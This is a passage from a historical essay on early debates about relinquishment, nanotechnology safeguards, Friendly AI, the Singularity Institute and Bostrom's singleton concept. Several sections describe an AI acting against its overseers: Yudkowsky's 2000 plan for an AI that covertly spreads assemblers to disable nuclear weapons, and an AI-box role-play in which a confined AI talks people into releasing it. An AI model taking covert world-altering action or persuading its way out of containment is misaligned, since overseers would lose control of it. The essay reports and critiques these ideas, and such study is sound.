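Kurzweil accepted some relinquishment. He said that he and Joy differed over its "granularity", and he favoured a "fine-grained" kind, in which engineers give up particular dangerous designs but keep working in the field. This sacrifices much less than a broad ban but is harder to verify. Any working laboratory is evidence that a broad ban has been violated, but permitted and forbidden work look much the same under a narrow ban, and a laboratory might switch from one to the other in weeks. The Biological Weapons Convention is narrow in this way, because it forbids the weapons but allows research on the germs.

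Either plan therefore requires someone to watch what people are doing. Kurzweil wanted ethical rules, regulators and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. Joy had told Salon that if individuals could not be free to use anything so powerful, then their actions, the information or the tools had to be restricted. The two men disagreed about how much to restrict, but Kurzweil's warning about totalitarianism applies to some extent to his own plan.

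Other critics thought Joy was asking for impossible foresight. In the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos Replies to Bill Joy*, the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos remarked that even in hindsight people can't say whether cars were good on balance. That is a fair objection to banning a technology because it seems likely to do more harm than good. But Joy was worried about irreversible mistakes, and people have more reason to be careful about those when they can't predict the consequences.

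### Rules for machines that copy themselves

The Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler had founded to prepare people for nanotechnology, had drafted the most detailed example of fine-grained relinquishment. Its guidelines, as Kurzweil quoted them to Congress, include these rules:

- Artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment.
- Developers should avoid letting a self-copying manufacturing system evolve.
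- Designs should limit how far replicators can spread and make them traceable.
- Where possible, only responsible people who have accepted the guidelines should be able to develop the manufacturing technology, though anyone may use the finished products.

The institute also proposed the artificial ingredient that Bostrom mentioned, and wanted replicators' products to be unable to copy themselves. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle proposed another safeguard, which he called the "broadcast architecture". His replicators would have to get their copying instructions from a secure central computer, rather than carrying them as a bacterium does, so a replicator that escaped could not multiply.

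Kurzweil thought such rules would probably prevent accidents. Hughes was also fairly reassuring about accidents, citing calculations by the nanotechnologist Robert Freitas. By one estimate, replicators could consume all the living matter on Earth in about a week. But runaway machines would probably run out of resources, burn up or spread slowly enough for people to respond.

Kurzweil was as worried as Bostrom about deliberate misuse, and he explained why by describing how an attacker could get around Merkle's design. The attacker could alter the replicator so that it keeps the instructions and passes them on to its copies. If designers gave it too little memory to hold the full set, the attacker could add more. Designers could encrypt the instructions and make them expire, but people had already broken that kind of protection on music files. Kurzweil concluded that every safeguard works only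 against attackers below a certain level of skill, so the defenders have to keep improving.

### Defences, and the case for a benevolent superintelligence

Kurzweil expected the defenders to manage this. If anyone made gray goo, he thought, there would also be "blue goo", police nanomachines much like Drexler's active shield. As evidence, he cited computer viruses, which people had once feared would ruin computer networks. Programmers had responded to each new virus and kept the problem to a nuisance. Kurzweil put the damage at well under 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. He added that people would work much harder to defend against something that could kill them, and that fewer people would be willing to release it.

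Merkle made a similar case in *IEEE Spectrum*. In the excerpt the Foresight Institute published, he argued that nanotechnology could identify and block attacks, and that distributed surveillance could quickly detect a country building up arms.

Joy had already answered this argument. He told Walker that attackers have the advantage because a defence has to be perfect, and no defence can be perfect against viruses that nobody has seen yet. Suppose a defence stops 99.9% of attacks and faces 1,000 of them over the years. If each attack has an independent chance of success, the chance of stopping them all is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A failure hardly matters with computer viruses, because people restore their files and carry on. But a failure rate of 0.1% is little comfort if a single failure could kill everyone. Joy's calculation is too pessimistic if a second line of defence can contain what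 the first one misses, as quarantine can contain some diseases. But Kurzweil's analogy assumes that people will always survive to make the next repair.

Joy also worried that a defensive system might attack the world it was supposed to protect, like an immune system that turns on the body. Kurzweil answered that nobody would choose to live without an immune system to avoid that risk. But each person has a separate immune system, so a fault in one makes only that person ill. A planet would have a single defensive system, or a few of the same design, and might not survive the first serious fault.

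Kurzweil thought that biological defences were falling behind. He told Congress that a terrorist does not have to put a new germ through clinical trials, while the scientists developing a remedy do. His proposals were practical and didn't require advanced AI. He wanted faster approval and much more money for antiviral drugs that work against many viruses at once.

Some of these writers thought ordinary defences would not be enough in the long run. By the middle of the decade Kurzweil was arguing that a defence has to be more intelligent than the threat it faces. Yudkowsky, who rejected relinquishment in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), looked to a benevolent superintelligence for protection. The reasoning is roughly that many people will eventually be able to build self-copying weapons, and no ban will stop all of them. A defender must therefore recognise weapons nobody has seen before and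 act faster than they spread. People are too slow for that, and attackers will have clever machines of their own, so only a defender cleverer than any attacker can be relied on. Since nobody could overrule such a defender, it has to want what is good for people.

The argument's weak point is its claim that only a superintelligence could provide an adequate defence. A defence doesn't always have to outwit the attacker. Health workers eradicated smallpox with a vaccine and patient searching for cases, and filtering the air in buildings would work against many germs, however clever their designer. Drexler's technical AI might also be enough. Advocates of superintelligence needed to show that all such measures would fail together, and they could not show this about weapons that did not yet exist.

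A guardian of this kind would also have to monitor every laboratory and perhaps every computer. Kurzweil had objected to broad relinquishment because it would require a totalitarian state, and a superintelligent guardian would need at least as much reach. Defenders can answer that a machine might ignore everything except dangerous replicators and never report what it saw to human officials. That is a real advantage over a secret police, but people would have to be very sure of the machine's goals before relying on it.

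The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed something less drastic in his *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, a discussion of Kurzweil's 2005 book. He wanted governments to regulate the values that designers give their machines. Some designers would disobey, so he also wanted to develop law-abiding AIs that could help detect and eliminate the illegal ones. AI would help enforce rules made by people, and no single machine would have to take charge of the world. But the law-abiding AIs would have to be at least as capable as the illegal ones, and Vinge had already warned that strict rules would make a machine less capable than an unrestricted one.

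Joy included intelligent robots among his three dangers because he thought they might compete with people and win. Those who wanted a superintelligent guardian were therefore proposing to build one of these dangers to control the other two. If secret laboratories and commercial rivalry would defeat a ban on engineered germs, they would also defeat a ban on unsafe AI. Yudkowsky later made a similar argument, that a halt would need everyone's cooperation. The guardian would then have to be built before any unsafe AI, as well as before the replicators. Kurzweil, who trusted defences against nearly everything else, considered an unfriendly AI the hardest threat of all because people would have nothing more intelligent to use against it.

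## The Singularity Institute turns from speed to safety, 2000 to 2004

Yudkowsky published a plan for building a superintelligence three months before Joy's essay appeared. On 27 July 2000 he, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build one. They wanted to create a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and redesign itself until it was far more intelligent. Yudkowsky still largely assumed that such a mind would discover what was right and do it, so he saw little reason to go slowly.

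The institute's tax forms give a slightly different impression. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the forms from 2000 to 2006 stated that its mission was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The wording on the first form may reflect what Yudkowsky thought some months after the founding, because American charities usually file the form for one year during the next, and by early 2001 he was writing at length about Friendliness.

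### The deadline

Much of the hurry came from fear of nanotechnology. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky estimated when each important technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He put nanotechnology at about 2010, AI at 2020, and uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer, at 2040. He thought that without intervention, the world would end in a war fought with nanotechnological weapons before anyone had built an AI. He therefore wanted AI built by 2010, preferably by 2005. More money and programmers could speed up AI, but he saw no way to bring uploading forward by thirty years.

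The evidence for this deadline was weak. Yudkowsky began with expert guesses, including Drexler's reported prediction of nanotechnology by 2015, and moved the date earlier after news of breakthroughs and large investments. He found Gubrud's arguments about an arms race convincing, but admitted that he could not picture the steps that would lead the world to war.

He nevertheless concluded that people could not "afford to be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get". This conclusion follows only if nearly every kind would be good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nanotechnology has a 50% chance of killing everyone if it comes before AI, and that haste raises the chance of AI coming first from 20% to 60%. If every superintelligence is benevolent, haste raises humanity's chance of survival from 60% to 80%. But suppose instead that a careful project has an 80% chance of producing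 a benevolent machine and a hasty one only 40%, and that people who survive nanotechnology must still survive the AI that comes later. Haste then lowers the chance of survival from 48% to 32%. The example shows how much the case for speed depended on the assumption that intelligence brings morality.

Yudkowsky expected the finished AI to act quickly and in secret. Using a small laboratory in the institute's basement, it would develop nanotechnology within days or weeks. Its assemblers would then spread unnoticed until there were enough to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. If governments passed laws that obstructed the project, he thought the programmers might move to Australia or China, or work anonymously over the internet. If nanotechnology arrived before AI, he wanted survival stations in space and an AI designed in advance to run on the much faster computers that nanotechnology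 would make possible.

The plan relied on volunteers around the world to develop the software in the open. Within weeks of the founding, Yudkowsky marked much of it obsolete and gave the job to a small private team. He did this because he thought he now understood seed AI well enough to build one with fewer people, not because he thought publishing the design would be dangerous.

### The design in "Creating Friendly AI"

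In June 2001 Yudkowsky released the first full version of *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length work on how to give a seed AI good goals that would last. A seed AI can rewrite any part of itself, including any rules meant to restrain it. Yudkowsky therefore relied on the idea that a mind with good goals would not want to change them, a point Bostrom also made in 2003. Yudkowsky's example was Gandhi, who was free to become evil but did not want to.

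Programmers may also describe a good goal badly. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat their statements as evidence about what Friendliness is, rather than as its definition, so that it could later find and correct their mistakes. This is a sensible way to handle small errors, but it does not help if the programmers fail to make the AI look for Friendliness.

He added a way to pause the AI during its period of rapid growth. In one version, the AI would call its programmers once it had made 50,000 improvements that nobody had checked, and at 51,000 it would stop and wait for them. But he also wanted this supervised growth to be fast enough that a project that ignored safety could not overtake it, which limited the time available for checking.

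Yudkowsky thought that a successful AI would probably become a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for the solar system that let people do as they liked except harm one another. He preferred a single Sysop to many independent superintelligences because he thought one of the many would eventually turn out to be an aggressor. With a single Sysop, people would take that risk only once, but nothing could save them if it turned out to be an aggressor. He was not very worried about giving one mind so much power, since he thought that humans abuse power because of how they evolved and that an AI need not share the tendency.

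### Its advice on policy

The work ends with a discussion of policy. Yudkowsky wanted Friendly AI to come before nanotechnology because he thought a Friendly AI could work on defences against replicators and refuse to design weapons, whereas the computers made possible by nanotechnology would make a dangerous AI easier to build. Like Bostrom in his advice of 2003, he did not weigh these benefits against the chance that a hurried attempt at AI would fail.

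Yudkowsky warned his readers to compare risks instead of avoiding whichever one they noticed. He imagined a choice between accepting a 20% existential risk and trying a plan with a 5% chance of avoiding all risk and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk. The plan ends in disaster 85.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.9), but he feared that people would choose it because it offers some hope of complete safety. His arithmetic is right, but he had no evidence that building Friendly AI was more like the 20% risk than the 90% one.

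His argument about computing power was more original. As computers improve, building an AI takes less skill, because raw speed can make up for a poor design, but working out how to make it Friendly takes as much skill as before. While computers are slow, only brilliant researchers can build an AI, and he hoped they could also make it safe. Later any good programmer could build one, and eventually somebody might build one by accident. With very fast computers, people could also breed programs by artificial selection instead of designing them, which he thought would make Friendliness harder. In that case, he thought humanity might survive if ten leading projects were competing, but not if there were a hundred. He concluded that the best time to build a Friendly AI was soon after AI first became possible.

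Later events partly support him. The leading AI systems of the 2020s came from training huge networks on vast numbers of chips, and their makers understand the results much less well than they would understand a program written by hand. But his conclusion does not follow from the fact that faster computers leave the problem of Friendliness as hard as before. A hard problem is easier to solve in thirty years than in five, so a delay would help if people could slow the work on AI while continuing the work on safety.

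Yudkowsky opposed regulation because he expected Congress or a committee of eminent scientists to enforce whichever theory sounded most plausible, probably something like Asimov's laws. He compared a law requiring Friendliness to one requiring well-organised code. Programmers who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked well organised, and no court could tell the difference. He accepted that a review board would do some good if one of the leading projects was less competent than the board, but he preferred to trust the brightest researchers.

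A test that proves an AI safe is hard to write, but a board can more easily refuse permission to anyone who can't explain why their AI would be safe. By Yudkowsky's later account, such a refusal would have been the right response to his earlier designs.

Yudkowsky thought relinquishment was practically impossible. Joy kept writing that "we" must give up these technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" existed. He argued that anyone who believed the whole world could give up AI should start with nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses. If most countries banned AI, he reasoned, computers would keep improving, and AI would come within reach of uncooperative states, then smaller groups, and finally a lone programmer. Like Kurzweil, he argued that a ban would favour the people who cared least about safety. A year earlier, he had been planning how to evade a ban himself.

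The remaining option was what Yudkowsky called selective support, choosing the technology one prefers and speeding it up. A ban achieves little until enough governments agree to it, but even the first supporter of a research project does some good. *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky's notice from April 2001, announced that the institute was starting to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects as well as studying it. The weakness of selective support is that research on a Friendly seed AI is also research on seed AI in general, so unless the institute kept its results secret, careless developers could use them as well as careful ones.

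### "I'm not ready"

In 2001 Yudkowsky still regarded Friendliness mainly as a precaution. He hoped to look back one day and say that the outcome had never been in doubt. In two essays from 2008, he described how he lost this confidence.

*My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008) traces the change to a science-fiction story Yudkowsky was trying to write, in which a physical effect forced certain outcomes without any mind choosing them. He had already been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and the imaginary effect gave him a third example of what he came to call an "optimization process", something that steers the future into a narrow range of possibilities. Described this way, intelligence has no inherent tendency to choose good outcomes. The same machinery will steer towards whatever goal its designers put in, including filling the universe with paperclips.

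He then looked again at the goal system he had designed in 1997. He decided that, as far as it made sense at all, it would have killed everyone and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. He now thought the system would have caused this disaster by working as intended.

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) dates this realisation to late 2002. Yudkowsky had no working program, so telling himself that he had almost destroyed the world would have been flattering. He still did not excuse himself, because he had fully intended to write one. He decided that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready", although this would lower his standing among AI researchers, who respected people with code to show.

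He also changed his mind about competition. AI researchers often told him that if they slowed down for safety, a less careful project would beat them. He had once made this argument himself. He now thought it was wrong to treat safety like an exam marked on a curve, in which the best candidate always passes, because even the most careful project could kill everyone if it was not careful enough.

The dates are uncertain. Yudkowsky wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he was not sure of the order of events or even the year, and a reader who had known his work at the time remembered most of the change happening about a year earlier. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, an introduction to the essays, dates the last step to 2003. The change was probably more gradual than his account, written six years later, suggests.

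At about the same time, the institute began working mostly on what researchers today call alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. Timelines records that in 2003 the institute cancelled Flare, the programming language it had been developing for its AI. That April, Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that he needed extremely bright programmers and hoped to attract them with a book about rational thinking. In 2004 he published a proposal about the goals a Friendly AI should have.

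### Why the institute still meant to build it

Yudkowsky had reversed his view of what a superintelligence would do by default, but he still thought the institute should build one. The institute did not change the mission on its tax forms until 2007. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he remarked that civilisation did not seem to be dealing with the friendliness of AI, "so our mission: just go do it".

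The two-sided view of AI partly explains this. Yudkowsky thought that a Friendly AI could end death and prevent a war fought with nanotechnology, so he would have lost a great deal by giving up on AI, while someone who saw only danger in it would have lost nothing. His discovery showed him how hard a Friendly AI would be to make, but it also gave him a new reason to want one, because such an AI could protect people from the unfriendly ones that he now expected others to build.

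But someone can believe all this and still want everybody to wait. Yudkowsky's case against waiting also depended on his belief that nobody could stop AI, which he had formed while he thought that AI was safe. He later admitted that when he first took the danger seriously, he had merely repeated his old arguments against bans. Those arguments may still have been correct, but delay had become more valuable. In 2001 he had said that a ban made sense only if a few years' delay was worth letting an uncooperative state or group develop AI first. A few years would be worth little to someone who had a good design and was waiting for money, but by 2003 he knew that he had no such design and needed time more than anything else.

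Money probably mattered too. A reader's comment under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* quotes a message from December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would gladly help a project to enhance human intelligence, but he thought it would need at least $100 million a year and a way around the legal problems with the US Food and Drug Administration. Meanwhile, computers kept getting faster, and a very small charity could afford theoretical work on AI.

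In another comment, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, said he thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a definite AI design would miss important things. He also thought the solution would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that waited for it would probably not be first. Another reader answered that there is no point in being first with a machine that kills everyone. Both points are good, and together they weaken the case for the institute building AI itself. If it waited until it knew how to make an AI safe, somebody else would probably build one sooner, and the institute's work would then help only if that project chose to use it.

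## Bostrom on the order of technologies and the singleton, 2002 to 2006

While Yudkowsky was choosing which technology to support, Nick Bostrom was working out a general policy on the order in which technologies arrive. He presented an early version of *Existential Risks* at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001 and published the paper in 2002. He thanked Bill Joy, among others, as well as Brian Atkins, who co-founded the Singularity Institute with Yudkowsky. Bostrom agreed with Joy that a new technology might be fatal, and with Joy's critics that nobody could block a useful one forever. He concluded that people should try to control when such technologies appear.

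### Slowing some technologies and speeding up others

Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of any feasible technology with large commercial potential. The world had many independent powers and fairly little surveillance, so someone would evade a ban on anything as easy to hide as nanotechnology. The ozone layer can recover even if a few factories secretly keep making the chemicals that destroy it, but a ban on self-copying weapons fails if even one group evades it.

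A ban on a technology may last ten years even if it can't last forever. Bostrom argued that people can affect how fast technologies develop, and possibly the order in which they arrive. He proposed "differential technological development", or trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. Yudkowsky's selective support involved only speeding up beneficial technologies.

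For nanotechnology, Bostrom wanted defences in place before many independent powers could obtain the weapons, because a secret that many people share is extremely hard to contain. In biology, he wanted to speed up the development of vaccines, antiviral and antibacterial drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostic tests, and to delay biological warfare agents and the means of spreading them. If a discovery helped attackers and defenders equally, he considered it neutral, unless a responsible country made it, in which case he considered it an advantage. That exception is risky, because nearly every government considers itself responsible and could use the exception to justify joining an arms race.

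It is also hard to tell in advance which research is dangerous. Bostrom described how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive to control mice accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones, and soon published the work. He used the case to show how hard it would be to contain biological knowledge, but it is also a problem for his policy, since few people would have put a mouse contraceptive on a list of technologies to slow down. The policy works better for technologies such as masks and sensors, which protect people without revealing much about how to attack them.

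Bostrom wrote less about how to slow technologies, except in one extreme case. He imagined that a laboratory has just built the first general-purpose assembler, other laboratories are close behind, and designs for dangerous replicators are already on the internet. Defences will take much longer to develop. He thought most countries would accept temporary limits on assemblers and thorough monitoring, and that the rest should face persuasion, then threats, and finally a pre-emptive attack. The attackers might compensate the people of the offending country, many of whom would bear little or no blame. He wanted the public to discuss this in advance, because democracies find it hard to act before they have seen a danger, and the first demonstration of this one might kill everyone.

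In Bostrom's example, everyone knows the replicators would work and the defences are not ready. A real government would have only estimates, and if these were wrong, it might start a nuclear war over a danger that did not exist. The example also shows that delay may depend on someone having the power to overrule any state that refuses to cooperate.

Bostrom also wanted to promote a few technologies that would help against many dangers, including better surveillance and ways of making people more intelligent. He admitted that dictators could use surveillance, and favoured the writer David Brin's proposal that citizens should also be able to watch the agencies that carry it out.

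### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom also listed superintelligence among the technologies to promote, although he ranked a badly programmed one among the more likely causes of sudden extinction. He thought superintelligence could advise on policy and greatly speed up research on nanotechnology, which would shorten the period in which people had dangerous replicators but no adequate defence against them.

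Suppose, with invented numbers, that this period would normally last ten years, with a 5% chance each year that somebody releases a fatal replicator. The chance of surviving it is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If a superintelligence makes the research ten times faster, the period lasts one year and the chance of survival is 95%. The replicators also arrive sooner, but in this example the danger depends on how long the period lasts, not when it starts. The benefit is smaller if people can't build and install the defences as quickly as the machine can design them.

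Bostrom thought that nanotechnology, by contrast, would do little to make superintelligence safer, with one main exception. It would make uploading human minds much easier, so anyone who thinks uploading is the safest way to reach superintelligence has a reason to want nanotechnology first. But he did not think uploading was obviously safe, because one uploaded person might improve their own mind until they were far more intelligent than everyone else, and then prevent anyone else from doing the same.

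Bostrom ranked superintelligence and nanotechnology again in his 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so people will have to face its risks whatever they do. If they build it before nanotechnology and it goes well, it may spare them the dangers of nanotechnology and many others. If nanotechnology comes first, they have to survive both. Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 had already put AI before nanotechnology, and Bostrom's 2002 paper cites a draft of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky made the same comparison in more detail in his 2008 chapter.

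Waiting may improve the odds of the gamble, which is presumably why Bostrom asked for care as well as speed. He did not give a way to weigh speed against care until later, when he distinguished dangers that build up over time from those that come once, with a transition.

Bostrom's 2002 paper includes another possible reason to hurry. If a good future has to include many of the people alive today, even a smooth transition to advanced technology eighty years from now would be a disaster, because almost all of them would be dead. Bostrom did not commit to this view. Someone who holds it has a much stronger reason to accept risk than someone who cares equally about people not yet born.

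### The goals of an unrivalled machine

The 2003 paper is mostly about the machine's goals. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might have no rival and might be able to kill, persuade or block anyone who opposed it. Like Vinge, he doubted that its makers could contain it, even if it could communicate only by text. As preliminary evidence, he cited a role-playing exercise in which Yudkowsky had played a confined AI and talked people into letting him out. This evidence is weak because the people he persuaded knew they were playing a game.

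Bostrom therefore wanted the machine's top goal to be friendliness to all humans and probably to many other sentient creatures. He was not very worried about how to divide the benefits. If the machine could produce enough wealth, even a tiny share would give someone a very long and very good life, so it mattered most that everybody got a share. This is a good answer to disputes over money, but it does less to settle disputes over religion, law or who is in charge, because people in those disputes often want to decide how others live.

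He also thought that the designers would not have to define the goal in full, because they could ask the machine to work out what people would want if they were more intelligent and had thought about it for a very long time. This would reduce the risk of a badly worded instruction producing a result nobody intended, or a "false utopia" that looks attractive today but lacks things people need to flourish. As with the design in *Creating Friendly AI*, this works only if the designers first give the machine the goal of acting on the answer.

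### What a singleton is

A superintelligence that nobody could resist would in effect rule the world, even if it was friendly. It would be an example of what Bostrom called a singleton, a term he used in the appendix to his 2002 paper and explained in a short note he wrote in 2005, *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2006). He defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent colonies in space within reach.

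A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or an uploaded person who had taken over the world. It could also have no ruler and arise from a shared moral code. Bostrom imagined a code that tells people to favour others who follow it. Once enough people follow the code and can tell who is breaking it, everyone else does better by joining, and eventually the whole world may follow it. He counted the result as a singleton if the code was detailed enough to make people act together towards common goals. A machine in charge might be almost invisible in daily life and enforce only a few basic conditions such as security, like the Sysop that Yudkowsky had described in 2001.

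According to Bostrom, all these arrangements can solve global coordination problems. In such a problem, each party does what makes sense for itself, and together they produce a result that none of them wants. His main examples were these:

- Rival states build up weapons that could destroy them all, and the build-up is expensive even if they never fight.
- Competing groups rush to colonise space and use up its resources in the race, as the economist Robin Hanson had predicted in a model.
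- One state or small group gets far ahead in technology and uses its lead to harm or rob everyone else.
- Competition gradually changes what people, or the minds that succeed them, are like and what they value.

Bostrom had explained the danger from competition in 2002. He expected uploaded minds and AIs to copy and modify themselves very quickly, so they could evolve much faster than people. Minds that spent some resources on unproductive "hobbies" would lose ground to those that only worked. If property were perfectly secure, the hobbyists would only own a shrinking share of total resources, but otherwise they might die out. A society could protect them by taxing the others, but it would then fall behind societies that did not. Bostrom concluded that the protection might last only with a single independent agent at the top.

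The assembler example adds another use for a singleton. If nearly anyone can make a weapon that kills everybody, every country has to enforce the limits, and a singleton could make sure they all do.

The definition is so broad that humanity could need a singleton without needing an AI in charge. A federation or a shared moral code might solve the same problem, and an advocate of rule by AI would have to show that these could not do so in time. Bostrom did not claim that an AI was the only way.

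Bostrom thought that a singleton of some kind would probably form eventually. He saw a trend towards one in the growth of human societies from bands into states and international organisations. A large lead in AI or nanotechnology could also produce one, and so could a catastrophe, just as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. But the political writer Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that history also supports the opposite forecast, because no state has ever ruled the whole world. A lead in AI may also not last long enough to produce a singleton. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) notes that much discussion of AI races, and even the early case for investing in AI companies, relies on the hypothesis that whoever gets there first can keep the advantage forever.

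### What would make a singleton safe

The main danger of a singleton is that it might be a bad one. When one country among many adopts ruinous policies, its people may emigrate, its rivals may overtake or invade it, and reformers can point to countries that do better. Bostrom observed that none of these checks would work against a bad singleton. With good enough surveillance and mind control, it might also last forever. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a totalitarian world government could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might make it more stable. So although a singleton could prevent an existential disaster, it could also be one, and Bostrom had included a repressive world government in his 2002 list of existential risks.

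Bostrom wrote that a singleton could be less dangerous if it preserved a variety of societies within it, let its inhabitants or their representatives choose its goals, and limited itself to a few tasks. He also warned against trying to create one by force while others had the power to resist.

These safeguards are more reliable in a world republic than in a single mind, because voters and courts could remove the republic's leaders without endangering the republic itself. If the singleton is one machine, nobody can enforce its limits, so its safety depends on whether it has the right goals before it gains power, as with Yudkowsky's Sysop.

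Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how a project that built the first AGI could end up governing the world without planning to. This could happen if AGI quickly led to superintelligence and the project kept control of it. The paper tentatively recommends that a coalition of democratic governments run such a project, rather than a company or one government, so that if one member became authoritarian the others could oppose it. Each country would have a fixed, weighted vote, so that none could gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens. The coalition would also share the benefits with countries outside it and promise to respect their sovereignty, to reduce the risk that those countries would steal the AI or attack the project.

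Forethought also recommends a temporary arrangement that the members must renegotiate after a set number of years, when AI could help them design something better. This would keep an early mistake from becoming permanent, but only if somebody can enforce the deadline. A project that no outsider can resist could ignore its own deadline, so the members would need to divide control of the AI so that each of them can stop it.

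Some writers doubt that any singleton could last. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) argues that no single agent or system of values could determine the entire future, or even stay coherent within a smaller domain. If so, a singleton could not become a permanent tyranny or provide permanent protection, though a tyranny that lasted a century could still kill a great many people.

### Spreading power instead

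Some members of the Foresight Institute's circle wanted to avoid a single ruler. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue that civilisation is already a superintelligence made up of people, machines and institutions, though it has no overall goal. Most dealings within it are voluntary, and people usually agree to a deal only if they expect to gain from it, so civilisation tends, imperfectly, to change in ways that benefit some people without harming others. The three would rather strengthen this process than replace it with a machine with a carefully chosen goal.

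Their main argument against Bostrom is that anyone able to give the first AGI the right goal should also be able to stop it from taking over. They would use that ability to distribute many AGIs that serve different people and keep one another in check. The designers would then not have to settle what humanity really wants, which philosophers have disagreed about for thousands of years. Their model is the United States Constitution, whose framers tried to prevent tyranny rather than create an ideal government.

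Peterson and colleagues are right that people can agree more easily on what to avoid than on what to aim for. But designers who can restrain their own AGI can't necessarily restrain everyone who later gets a copy, and distributing it widely could give many people dangerous abilities. Checks and balances also require that no party suddenly outgrows all the others. Peterson and colleagues agree with Bostrom that a sudden takeover by one AGI is more likely than a gradual transition, so their plan depends on people acting before such a takeover.

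Another problem with the plan is that voluntary exchange would benefit only people who own something if AGI makes human skills almost worthless, as Peterson and colleagues expect. They propose giving everyone alive on a certain day an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space, an idea they take from Drexler. Those shares would be worth something only if powerful AGIs respected them.

For nanotechnology, the paper proposes a version of Drexler's active shield in which many systems watch both possible attackers and one another. The systems would reveal information to people only after detecting something on an agreed list of dangers. As a precedent, the paper describes ThinThread, a surveillance program at the US National Security Agency that kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to connect them with serious crime. The agency cancelled it shortly before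 the attacks of September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar program that lacked these protections. The case suggests that privacy safeguards are technically possible, but that whoever runs the system can remove them.

All the major powers would have to switch on the shield at the same time. Engineers could probably design nanotechnology long before anyone could build it, which would leave time to prepare a shield but also let states prepare weapons. Whoever could build it first might attack, and fear of this would give even peaceful states a reason to strike first. Peterson and colleagues admit they see "no simple answer" to this problem.

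They describe the finished shield as an effective monopoly of force. The shield might well count as a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition, since it would prevent threats to itself and enforce common rules everywhere. The disagreement is then over whether one mind or institution should control that force.

Both the shield and the balance among AGIs require computers that attackers can't break into. Peterson and colleagues make their best point here against the idea that only a superintelligence could protect people from a superintelligence. Programmers can prove mathematically that some software obeys certain rules, as they have for seL4, the small core of an operating system. If the proof is correct and its assumptions hold, greater intelligence doesn't help an attacker break those rules. The assumptions may fail, for instance if somebody has tampered with the chips. Companies also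 tend to reject secure software if it costs even 3% more than the ordinary kind, so the main obstacle may be persuading people to use it.

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) give another reason to prefer many AIs. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, they argue that diverse groups of AI agents are more likely to make deep discoveries than a single superintelligent agent. This would be a reason not to rely on one mind to invent every defence, but a weaker argument against a singleton, because a singleton could contain many different agents.

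### Coordination and defence without a ruler

Assadi's paper is also about Bostrom's fear that competition will determine what future minds are like. It uses the spread of farming as a historical example. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win their conflicts over territory, an outcome nobody chose for humanity as a whole. Assadi considers three things that might each prevent a similar outcome: a world government, strong cooperation among independent powers, or a large and lasting advantage for defence.

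Cooperation can work without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. They enforced the system themselves. But any fisher could see who was in the wrong spot, and a cheat gained only some extra fish. Someone secretly building replicators would be much harder to detect, and the others might not survive to punish them.

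Technology might make promises between states more reliable. Assadi suggests that countries could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build robots to enforce it. But each side would have to be sure that the other had not sabotaged the robots. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked trustworthy but gave false results. The winning program could identify an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, which would have let a country pretend to dismantle weapons it was keeping.

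A strong enough defence would make agreement unnecessary, because each group could live as it liked without being conquered. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life partly because, for thousands of years, farmers could not reach them by sea. Assadi leaves open whether future technology will favour defence, and Bostrom expected replicators to favour attackers at first.

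Assadi combines the three possibilities in a simple calculation. If competition is bound to decide the future unless at least one of them occurs, then the chance that it does so is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others).

Someone who gives each remedy a 50% chance of working if the previous ones have failed gets 12.5%. To get below 1%, each chance would have to be about 79%. The result depends heavily on the assumption that competition always wins when all three are missing. Assadi does not claim to know the probabilities.

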